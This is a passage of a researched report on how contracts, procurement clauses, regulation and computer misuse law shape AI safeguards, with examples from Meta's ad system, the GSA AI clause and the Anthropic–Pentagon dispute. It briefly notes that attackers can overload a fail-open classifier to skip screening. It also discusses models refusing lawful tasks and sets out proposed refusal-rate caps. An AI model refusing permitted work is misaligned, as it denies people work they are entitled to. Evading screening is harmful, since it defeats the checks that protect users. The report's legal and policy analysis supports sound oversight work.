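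In the EU, data on race fall under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. The AI Act originally created an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it, under conditions, to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The main conditions are:

- The company can't test for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
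- It limits reuse, secures the data, controls access and doesn't pass the data to others.
- It deletes the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The exception permits testing for bias but doesn't permit using race to score applicants. Sex and age aren't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a company needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them in bias tests.

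The deletion rule makes it harder to compare defenses over time. If a provider deletes its test data after correcting the first model, it may have no data for testing a later version that uses more noise. The provider should plan the comparisons in advance and keep the group-level results, which are much less sensitive than the records. The records need strong protection, since a file that links loan applicants to their ethnicity could do serious harm if stolen.

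### Meta's ad delivery system

A company can also use a privacy defense inside its bias testing, which makes the results harder to check. In June 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department claim that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the VRS works. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction among advertisers. The VRS raises or lowers an ad's bid so that the people who see the ad more closely match the people eligible to see it. The settlement measured the remaining difference as

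$$V=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g\,|e_g-d_g|$$

where e_g is group g's share of all ads shown to the eligible audience over 30 days, and d_g is its share of the times this ad appeared. If men and women each had 50 percent of the eligible total but the ad went 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, the variance would be 10 percent. For ads shown at least 1,000 times, variance had to be at most 10 percent by sex for 91.7 percent of ads, and by estimated race for 81 percent.

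Meta estimated race from surnames and zip codes and used differential privacy to protect the measurements. After every k showings of an ad, it added noise to the count for each group, and the VRS used only these noisy counts to adjust bids. Meta also added noise to the figures it gave the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta did not disclose k or epsilon, even to Guidehouse.

Suppose, for example, that an ad appears 300 times, 177 times to women and 123 times to men, and that women and men each make up half of the eligible audience. The true variance is 9 percent, so the ad passes. If Meta adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each count, the chance that the reported variance exceeds 10 percent is about 0.1 percent. If the standard deviation is 14, the chance is about 38 percent. A reviewer who doesn't know the amount of noise can't tell whether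 a reported failure is real, and noise can also make a failing ad appear to pass. For an ad shown 30,000 times in the same proportions, even the larger noise would hardly change the reported variance.

Guidehouse had little other evidence. Meta paid the firm, which the Justice Department had approved, and sent it aggregate figures every four months. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared them with the targets, but it had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads. Imana and colleagues point out that even if it had run test ads, Meta could have attributed any discrepancy to the noise.

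Imana and colleagues tested the VRS themselves by buying 36 pairs of matching ads and labeling one ad in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. Without the VRS, all 18 ads tested for race had a variance above 10 percent. With it, all 18 matching ads were below 10 percent, and 15 were below 5 percent. The VRS therefore seems to have worked by the settlement's measure, though the team had to estimate the eligible shares from the average results of the ads that used the VRS, which partly assumes that the system worked. Separate estimates of the audience's makeup gave nearly the same shares, which makes the result more credible.

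But ads with the VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six tests with a hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Splitting the budget equally among groups reached more people from every group for the same money in most tests, so fairness didn't require the lower reach. Meta had also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, but variance stayed above 10 percent in tests of the same hair product ad under those labels.

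The settlement's terms had other weaknesses. They counted showings instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also gave every ad equal weight, however often it was shown. The target for race allowed Meta to leave out 19 percent of ads. Using political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that leaving out the most-shown 19 percent would exempt 78.9 percent of all showings. They didn't find that Meta had done this, but they recommend that reviewers check for it.

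Meta had a legitimate reason to protect estimates of people's race. But Imana and colleagues question how much protection the noise added, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate. Keeping epsilon secret was harder to justify, because differential privacy's guarantee holds even if an attacker knows epsilon and the noise distribution. The researchers recommend that future settlements require certification that the company applied differential privacy correctly. A settlement could also require the company to give the reviewer epsilon, k and the noise distribution, so that the reviewer can calculate each ad's margin of error.

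## Contract terms that require, override or restrict safeguards

Meta agreed to use its bidding system to settle a government lawsuit, but companies more often accept limits on their defenses by signing ordinary contracts with suppliers and customers. These contracts can also affect companies that never signed them, because each company in a supply chain has to require the next to make some of the same promises.

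### The chain from model provider to customer

Suppose a software company rents a language model from a model provider, uses it to build a tool that summarizes patient letters, and sells the tool to a hospital. The software company has contracts with both the hospital and the model provider, but they have no contract with each other.

Terms still pass along the whole chain. The model provider's usage policy binds the software company, which must make hospital staff follow it too. In the other direction, if the hospital insists that patient data stay in the EU, the software company needs the same promise from the model provider. Lawyers call a term that a supplier must impose on its own subcontractors a flow-down.

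When a software company's contracts with its customer and its model provider don't match, the software company still has to meet its obligations to the customer. For example, a hospital might require notice of a security incident within 72 hours of its discovery anywhere in the chain, while the model provider has 72 hours to tell the software company. The notice could then arrive just as the software company's own deadline expires. The software company needs notice within about 48 hours to have a day left for its own report.

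A small company can rarely negotiate such a change. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The company uses its AI provider's service under a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate, yet a proposed government clause would have required it to certify that the provider followed every term. Such a company can look for another provider or turn down the customer. It can also run an open model on its own servers, but then it has to supply all the defenses itself.

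### Response times and availability

In a service level agreement, a supplier promises a measurable quality of service, usually with a partial refund if the service falls short. Amazon's published agreement for Bedrock, which gives customers access to many companies' models, has promised 99.9 percent uptime each month. Customers with live users often want a promise about response time as well, and every classifier that screens prompts or answers uses some of the time that promise allows.

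Suppose the software company promises that the first words of a summary will appear within 1,500 milliseconds (ms). The network takes 150 ms and an input classifier takes 200 ms. The model needs 600 ms to produce its first token and then writes 80 tokens a second. An output classifier must wait about 500 ms for the model to write a 40-token piece of text, then takes 100 ms to check it.

| Design | Calculation (ms) | First words appear after |
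|---|---|---|
| No classifiers | 150 + 600 | 750 ms |
| Input check, then output checked 40 tokens at a time | 150 + 200 + 600 + 500 + 100 | 1,550 ms |
| The same, with the input check running while the model starts | 150 + 600 + 500 + 100 | 1,350 ms |
| Input check, then output checked 20 tokens at a time | 150 + 200 + 600 + 250 + 100 | 1,300 ms |
| Input check, then the whole 400-token answer checked at once | 150 + 200 + 600 + 5,000 + 100 | 6,050 ms |

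The second and last designs break the promise. Running the input check while the model starts saves 200 ms, but the company computes some answers that it then throws away. It is also unsafe if the model can act, for instance by sending an email, before the check finishes. Checking smaller pieces is faster, but the classifier sees less text at a time and may let the start of a harmful answer through. Checking the whole answer lets the classifier see all of the text, but the contract doesn't allow it.

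Most speed promises cover a percentage of requests, which leaves less time for safeguards than these typical times suggest. If the model is too slow on 3 percent of requests and a classifier independently stalls on another 3 percent, about 5.9 percent of answers arrive late. The company then breaks a promise to answer 95 percent of requests on time, even though each part alone would have met it.

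Each classifier that an answer depends on also reduces availability. An uptime of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If an answer needs the model and both classifiers, each with that uptime and failing independently, the expected total is about 130 minutes. When a classifier fails, the company can let requests through unscreened, which keeps the tool running but lets an attacker avoid screening by overloading the classifier. Or it can refuse all requests until the classifier recovers and pay the refund. A hospital that cares about safety should agree in the contract that such a shutdown doesn't count as downtime.

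Better classifiers ease the conflict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that input and output classifiers stopped most jailbreaks in tests but increased computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic later described a version that adds about 1 percent. These figures don't measure delay, so a company still has to time the classifiers in its own product.

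### Subprocessors and data location

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorization to bring in another company, called a subprocessor, to handle that data, and must impose the same data protection duties on it. Customers usually give general permission in the contract and can object to each new subprocessor during a notice period. Microsoft has promised six months' notice in its standard data protection terms before a new subprocessor gets access to customer data.

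Notice periods protect customers from unknown companies, but they also delay defenses. Suppose attackers start hiding instructions in patient letters, and the software company finds a specialist service that detects them. The service would read every letter, so it would be a new subprocessor. With a 30-day notice period, the hospital's tool would stay exposed for a month. The software company could avoid the delay by running the specialist's classifier on its own servers, so the specialist never sees the letters. It could also name a backup screening service in the original contract.

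Limits on data location affect staff as well as servers. Microsoft says that when customers run its Azure OpenAI service in the European Economic Area, the employees who review flagged prompts are located there too. A smaller provider that made the same promise might have no reviewers on duty at night in Europe, and it couldn't hand an urgent case to colleagues in California.

### Bans on reverse engineering

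OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid business customers from reverse engineering their services or using them to build competing models. The software company has to pass these bans on to the hospital. The bans let the provider close the account and sue, but they don't technically prevent a copying attack. They can also protect trade secrets in the EU, where studying or taking apart a lawfully held product is generally a legal way to learn its secrets unless a contract forbids it.

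The same ban can hinder security testing. The software company may want to send its own tool 10,000 hostile queries to see whether patient data leak, which looks like an attack to the model provider. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that terms of service and account suspensions deter independent safety research. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. A business customer can ask for something narrower, such as written permission to run specified tests from named accounts.

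### Indemnities that depend on safeguards

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages if someone sues. Several AI providers offer one against copyright claims over a model's output, and some make it conditional on safeguards. To qualify for Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, customers who build on Azure OpenAI have had to take certain measures. For text generation, these have included filters for protected material and jailbreak attempts, a system message with an instruction to avoid infringement, and tests whose results the customer keeps. OpenAI's business terms have excluded claims from their indemnity where the customer disabled or ignored relevant filters or safety features.

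Under such a condition, a customer can switch the filter off but loses the indemnity by doing so. Suppose a publisher that uses a model faces a 0.5 percent chance each year of a copyright suit costing $4 million. The indemnity is worth $20,000 a year on average. If the filter blocks legitimate work worth $50,000 a year, the publisher would save money on average by switching it off. But a small publisher might not survive a $4 million loss, so it may sensibly keep the filter on anyway.

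The customer should also be able to prove that the required filter was on when the model produced the disputed text. A dated record of its settings can show this without storing prompts, so it works with zero data retention. Adding a second filter from another company is usually harmless, but the customer could lose its cover if it replaces the provider's filter, even with a better one.

### The US government's clause for language models

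The largest buyers can write the terms themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other US agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published a draft of clause 552.239-7001 for contracts involving AI. It issued a much narrower revision in June, and at the end of September it issued the text now in force.

| | March draft | June revision | In force since October 19 |
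|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| What the government may do with the model | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
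| Suppliers covered | Every AI service provider, through the contractor's liability | Four supply-chain roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data and do listed AI work |
| When the government may suspend use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |

GSA issued the current text as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal process for amending them. Contracting officers could use it immediately and may also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A formal rule and another round of public comment are still to come, so the wording may change again.

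GSA's current AI contract clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The official March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), likewise gave the clause precedence over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or its AI provider. Terms that don't conflict with the clause still apply, so a vendor's ban on reverse engineering could remain in force, while its right to reuse customer data would not.

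The March draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. It prohibited the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but exempted the vendor from having to retrain the model or alter its weights.

Those two sentences would have treated similar safeguards differently depending on where the vendor had put them. The vendor could have kept a model's refusal to answer questions about explosives if the model had learned it during training, but would apparently have had to switch off a separate classifier that blocked the same questions under the vendor's policy. Vendors would therefore have had a reason to build refusals into the weights, where mistakes are harder to correct.

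GSA dropped the broad license in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of each contract and to the model's commercially available features. Neither the Wiley alert nor Will reports that the current clause restores the old wording. An agency can still ask for lawful-use language in an individual order, so a vendor should check the scope of work as well as the clause.

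**Limits on data use.** The March draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff typed into a model and everything the model returned. Vendors could not use this data to train or improve any AI model, and the June revision kept the ban on training. The March draft also required vendors to keep government data separate from other customers' data, limit human review of it to what was strictly necessary, and log each time a person viewed it.

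These limits protect confidential work, but they also stop vendors from learning from attacks. If an intruder tries a new jailbreak on an agency's chatbot, the vendor can block it on that chatbot as part of performing the contract, but it can't add the intruder's prompts to the training data for the classifier that protects its other customers. The March draft also barred vendors from using government data to inform their "operations or other business decisions". Read literally, that could have stopped a vendor from using what it saw in agency traffic to choose its next defense.

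The current clause makes security work easier in one respect. Will reports that it lets providers of security, hosting and technical support see government data to the extent necessary to perform the contract. It also adds a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works, even if only in combination. A count of suspicious queries per account might fall under this definition, since the pattern of an agency's queries over a month could reveal what the agency is working on. Vendors that rely on such counts should agree in writing with the agency on whether the definition covers them.

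**Flow-down.** In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for any company that "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June revision replaced this with separate clauses for companies that develop the model, host it, adapt it or sell the finished product. One firm can fill several roles, so contractors would have had to classify each supplier before choosing its clauses.

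Industry groups objected to the June version as well. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that providers of standard commercial products probably could not comply. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that uses its model, and so no occasion to accept the clause.

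GSA moved toward a principle the chip maker Nvidia had urged in its comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The duties now flow down to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. A developer that publishes a model and never sees the agency's data does not seem to be bound by them. The contractor must still use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must report a material violation to the government within 72 hours, so its subcontracts need a shorter reporting deadline.

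Under the clause, contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, which are released with their code and training data as well as their parameters. The exception doesn't cover models released with only their parameters. This gives some advantage to models whose training data outsiders can inspect for poisoning, although few of the strongest open models qualify.

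**Notice of weakened safeguards.** A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases biased output, decreases safety guardrails or degrades performance. The March draft had a similar duty. Neither version sets a numerical threshold for "materially". Suppose a vendor loosens a filter to reduce false alarms, and the share of attacks it catches falls from 95 to 90 percent. The share that gets through has doubled, so a cautious vendor would report the change, even though it could also be described as a drop of five percentage points.

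Strengthening a filter can also trigger the duty to report, because the change may count as degraded performance if the stricter version refuses many legitimate questions. The seven-day period lets a vendor respond to an attack before reporting the change, which is better for security than requiring advance notice. But the agency may rely on a weakened filter for up to a week without knowing it.

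The March draft required vendors to summarize the steps between a prompt and an answer, and to explain why the system routed a request to one model rather than another. A vendor would therefore have had to disclose that it sends risky prompts to a more restricted model. In June, GSA added that contractors need not reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets, which lets them protect some of the details an attacker would want.

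Commentators were mostly relieved by the current text. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the clearer definition of government data, which resembles one she had proposed. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that contractors could know what that means. Because an agency can also suspend use at any time, this vague test gives it considerable influence over how a vendor trains its model.

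### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

GSA published its March draft while the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over nearly the same wording. GSA had just removed Anthropic from its contract programs, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, based on the later appeals opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude model for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on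 February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. In court, the government also raised the security concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed.

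Anthropic replied that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. It also argued that the law doesn't yet account for AI's ability to build a detailed profile of a person from data the government can buy. In response to the security argument, it told the court that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the military's classified systems.

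Two courts heard the case because the Pentagon had acted under two procurement laws. Challenges under one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. That court temporarily blocked the designation in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In August it ruled for the company.

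The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national security risk. Judge Henderson dissented. The California ruling concerns a different designation, so it doesn't cancel this decision, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

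On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling lets the Secretary exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, given that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

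Civilian agencies still buy from Anthropic. On October 27, GSA announced an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A contractor that serves both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may therefore need two versions of its product, each with a different model and its own defenses.

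### Use restrictions and built-in safeguards

Anthropic's two prohibitions were promises in a contract and didn't change what Claude could do. A written restriction works only if the vendor can detect a breach and respond to it. A vendor can monitor traffic and close accounts when a chatbot runs on its own servers, but it can do much less once the model runs on a classified network that its staff can't see.

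A built-in safeguard, such as a trained refusal or an output classifier, acts on every request regardless of what the contract permits. A buyer could obtain a lawful-use clause and the model could still refuse some lawful tasks. In its Pentagon agreement, announced at the end of February, OpenAI accepted lawful-use wording but said that it kept full discretion over its technical safeguards and would run the models in the cloud, with its own cleared staff involved.

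Technical safeguards and legal limits can't fully replace each other. A classifier can recognize a request for malware fairly well, but it can't determine whether an analyst who asks for everyone present at two addresses has a warrant, so a statute or contract has to set that limit. A written ban on making malware won't stop someone who has stolen an employee's password.

The main security objection to removing safeguards for a trusted buyer is that a thief could use the buyer's account. Suppose a military cyber unit needs a model that writes attack code. If the vendor switches off the relevant filter for the whole department, anyone who breaks into any of the department's accounts gets the unrestricted model. The vendor could instead remove the filter only for the unit's accounts, require hardware keys for them, and let the unit's own security staff keep the logs. The unit would then have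 the model it lawfully needs, and the filter would stay on for the department's other accounts.

### Who should control the safeguards

Buyers have good reasons to want control. A hospital or an army can't rely on a tool that may start refusing tasks because the vendor has changed its policy. A government can also argue that it is accountable to voters and courts, while a private company answers mainly to its owners. But CGP (2026), an industry coalition, noted that the administration also wants to promote commercial AI, and argued that GSA's June draft departed from common commercial practice. Buyers who insist on unusual terms may have fewer and weaker products to choose from.

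Vendors want to maintain the same safeguards for every customer. If 30 customers each have their own filter settings, the vendor has to test each fix for a new jailbreak 30 times, and the customers with the rarest settings will probably wait longest. Vendors also know more than most buyers about how their models fail. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, which would make it harder for a vendor to insist on a limit even when its technical case is strong.

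A buyer has a stronger claim to decide what a system is for than how it is designed. A contract can set limits on results and leave the technique to the vendor, as a standard for Article 15 of the AI Act could. For example, an agency could write 2,000 test tasks that are lawful and typical of its work. If the vendor's standard safeguards refuse 60 of them, the refusal rate is 3 percent. The contract could cap this rate at 1 percent, or 20 tasks, and also cap the share of simulated attacks that succeed.

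Such a contract can't settle a disagreement about what the model should be used for. Anthropic objected to two uses, and a lower refusal rate would not have resolved that objection. A buyer that can't accept a vendor's limits can normally buy from another vendor. The Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems, and the petition before the D.C. Circuit concerns whether the 2018 law allows such a ban when a company has shown no hostility.

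## Rules on testing and updating defenses

A contract can cap the share of simulated attacks that succeed, but someone must run those attacks, repeat them as attackers adapt, and repair any defense that fails. Law can slow the repairs by requiring validation or approval first. It can also slow the testing, because honest testers often use the same methods as criminals.

### Change plans for medical devices

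In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize most AI-enabled medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. Manufacturers usually file a 510(k) submission, in which they argue that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They generally need a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

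A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future changes approved in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
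- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

A hypothetical tool flags suspicious moles in photographs, and some clinics alter photographs of harmless moles so that the tool flags them and insurers pay for their removal. The manufacturer's plan could allow retraining on newly discovered kinds of altered photographs. The method might require the new model to catch at least 92 percent of cancers in ordinary photographs and resist at least 80 percent of the alterations. If the impact assessment identified a risk that retraining lowers accuracy on darker skin, the method would need a separate test for that.

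The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to identify foreseeable updates early, link them to testing and cybersecurity protocols, and implement the updates exactly as planned. A manufacturer that skips a planned test loses the benefit of the plan for that change.

| Security change to the mole tool | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Retraining on altered photographs by the method in the plan | No new submission |
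| Retraining by a method outside the plan | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Patching a software library without affecting the tool's results | Usually no new submission, even without a plan |
| Adding a filter that rejects some photographs | Depends on whether the plan covers it and how it affects diagnosis |
| Lowering the 92 percent requirement in the plan | Usually a new submission |

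Under separate FDA guidance from 2017, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, such as a patch, probably needs no new 510(k) if it has no other effect on the device. Retraining rarely meets that condition because it also changes the model's answers to some ordinary photographs.

Federal law also requires makers of internet-connected devices to plan for fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and to issue patches as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. A manufacturer whose model needs retraining may therefore have to act quickly while also seeking approval.

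The case for FDA review is strong, because a hastily retrained tool could miss cancers in patients no attacker targeted. A plan preserves most of that protection and saves months on updates the manufacturer foresaw, but it helps much less when a new attack calls for a new kind of defense. Describing future changes very broadly probably wouldn't solve this, because the FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

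### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act also treats planned changes more leniently. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

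It is unclear when a defense "affects" compliance. Suppose adversarial training raises the share of attacks a credit model resists from 60 to 80 percent but lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. Both figures matter under Article 15. A provider could argue that only a change that threatens compliance "affects" it, but a cautious provider would assume that an improvement might too. A provider can avoid the question by describing foreseeable retraining, with test limits, in its original assessment.

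The delay also depends on who does the assessment. Providers of credit-scoring systems generally assess their own systems, so a new assessment takes staff time, but they don't have to wait in a queue. Many medical devices need an outside assessor.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties. This makes sense, because the original provider can't vouch for a model that someone else has retrained. But the rule discourages a bank from hardening a credit model it has bought, even if the bank sees attacks before the original provider does. Adding a filter in front of the model is less likely to make the bank a provider, but it still could if the filter affects the system's compliance.

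Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They think this may work for conventional AI but not for agents that plan and act by themselves. The assumption is also a poor fit for security, because an unchanged model becomes less safe as attackers learn about it. The British government has consulted on an "AI Growth Lab" that would relax selected rules in a controlled setting. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation closes consultation on AI Growth Lab* reports that the proposal responds to concerns that existing rules assume static products.

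The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would create a similar checkpoint for chatbots. A provider would have to assess the risks to children before updating a chatbot available to them with a "materially different feature or version". The assessment could stop an update that makes a chatbot more dangerous for children. But the clause has no exception for urgent security fixes, so a provider would have to decide whether a new filter against jailbreaks is a materially different feature.

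### Bank guidance on model risk

US banks have more freedom. On April 17, 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The old guidance called for people independent of a model's developers to validate it, including after material changes. Banks and their service providers relied heavily on that guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

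The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but each bank decides how to fit them to its risks. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can therefore shorten its validation after an attack without breaking a federal rule, although its internal policies or contracts may still require the older process.

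Some defenses fall outside the guidance's definition of a model. The definition covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, but excludes deterministic rule-based processes that don't rest on such theories. A fraud model that a bank retrains to resist evasion is therefore covered, while a handwritten rule that blocks certain transactions usually isn't. A filter that is a trained classifier would probably be covered, unless it is a generative model. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

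### A timeline for one attack

Suppose thieves discover that a bank's fraud model rates a stolen card as less risky if they first use it for a small charity donation, and they get 100 fraudulent purchases a day past the model this way. The bank can write a rule that holds large purchases made soon after a small donation, or it can retrain the model. Retraining takes longer, partly because the bank must wait for customers to report enough fraud to train on, and partly because independent staff spend 30 days validating the new model.

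| Step completed | Rule-based filter | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | Day 1 | Day 14 |
| Rule written or model retrained | Day 2 | Day 21 |
| Testing or validation | Day 3 | Day 51 |
| Defense in use | Day 4 | Day 56 |

The rule stops 90 percent of the fraudulent purchases for 16 days. The thieves then replace the donation with a parking fee, and the rule stops nothing. The bank takes another four days to write a new rule, and the cycle repeats. The retrained model stops 80 percent of the fraudulent purchases in every version of the trick, including purchases that the rules miss.

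| Response | Fraudulent purchases that succeed in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 9,000 |
| One rule, never updated | 7,560 |
| Retrained model only | 6,280 |
| A new rule each time the thieves adapt | 2,700 |
| New rules and the retrained model | 1,852 |

Over these 90 days, updating the rules helps much more than retraining the model, even though the retrained model is the more general defense. Most of the difference comes from the first 56 days, when the retrained model isn't yet in use. If the bank relied on the model alone, cutting validation from 30 days to 10 would prevent 1,600 more fraudulent purchases. If a comparable change to a medical device needed a 510(k), a 90-day review would delay the retrained model until about day 146, too late to stop anything in the period shown.

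Those 30 days of validation can still be worth the delay. If the bank handles a million purchases a day and retraining accidentally raises the share of honest purchases the model blocks from 0.5 to 0.7 percent, it will block another 2,000 honest purchases every day. Validation could catch this error before deployment, and might also show that most of the affected customers belong to one group.

Filters need similar scrutiny. If the bank has 20 rules that each hold a different 0.05 percent of honest purchases, together they hold 10,000 a day. No single rule looks harmful, and the bank may never validate the whole set because each rule falls outside the definition of a model. A sensible policy would let staff add a rule immediately, but would give each rule an expiry date and require a review of all the rules together.

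A defense outside the model, such as an input filter, leaves the model's weakness in place. Anyone who gets past the filter, or steals the model and runs it elsewhere, can still exploit that weakness. An input filter does little against membership inference that uses normal-looking queries. It can block a known backdoor trigger, but it can't remove the backdoor from the model's parameters. Rules that delay retraining therefore matter most for threats that only a change to the model can fix.

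The bank could shorten the wait by validating its retraining process before any attack. Independent staff would agree in advance on the data sources, the tests and the minimum scores, much as in an FDA change plan. After an attack, they would check only the new model's results and could use it first on a small share of transactions, with the old model ready to take over.

### Computer misuse law and outside testers

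A company can test its own model by attacking it, but its staff may share the builders' assumptions, and outsiders often try attacks that the staff would not. In the United States, the law that outside testers worry about most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access.

Courts long disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service could count as exceeding authorized access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Narayanan (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, summarizes a paper in which Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues applied the statute to evasion, model extraction, membership inference and poisoning. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading, and expected this to encourage security research.

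In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use that database. A researcher who sends hostile prompts through their own account is therefore unlikely to commit this offense just by breaking the provider's terms, though the Court left open whether contractual limits can ever matter. The Act separately bans intentionally damaging a computer without authorization, so poisoning a model without permission to test it is much riskier than sending it queries.

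In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a test for something like political bias. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account, and the department can withdraw it.

Closing a researcher's account can stop a test just as a lawsuit can. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 hostile prompts. A researcher whose account is closed after 100 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure, compared with 95 percent after 3,000 prompts. Attackers can get around the ban by opening new accounts under false names, while honest researchers who respect it have to stop.

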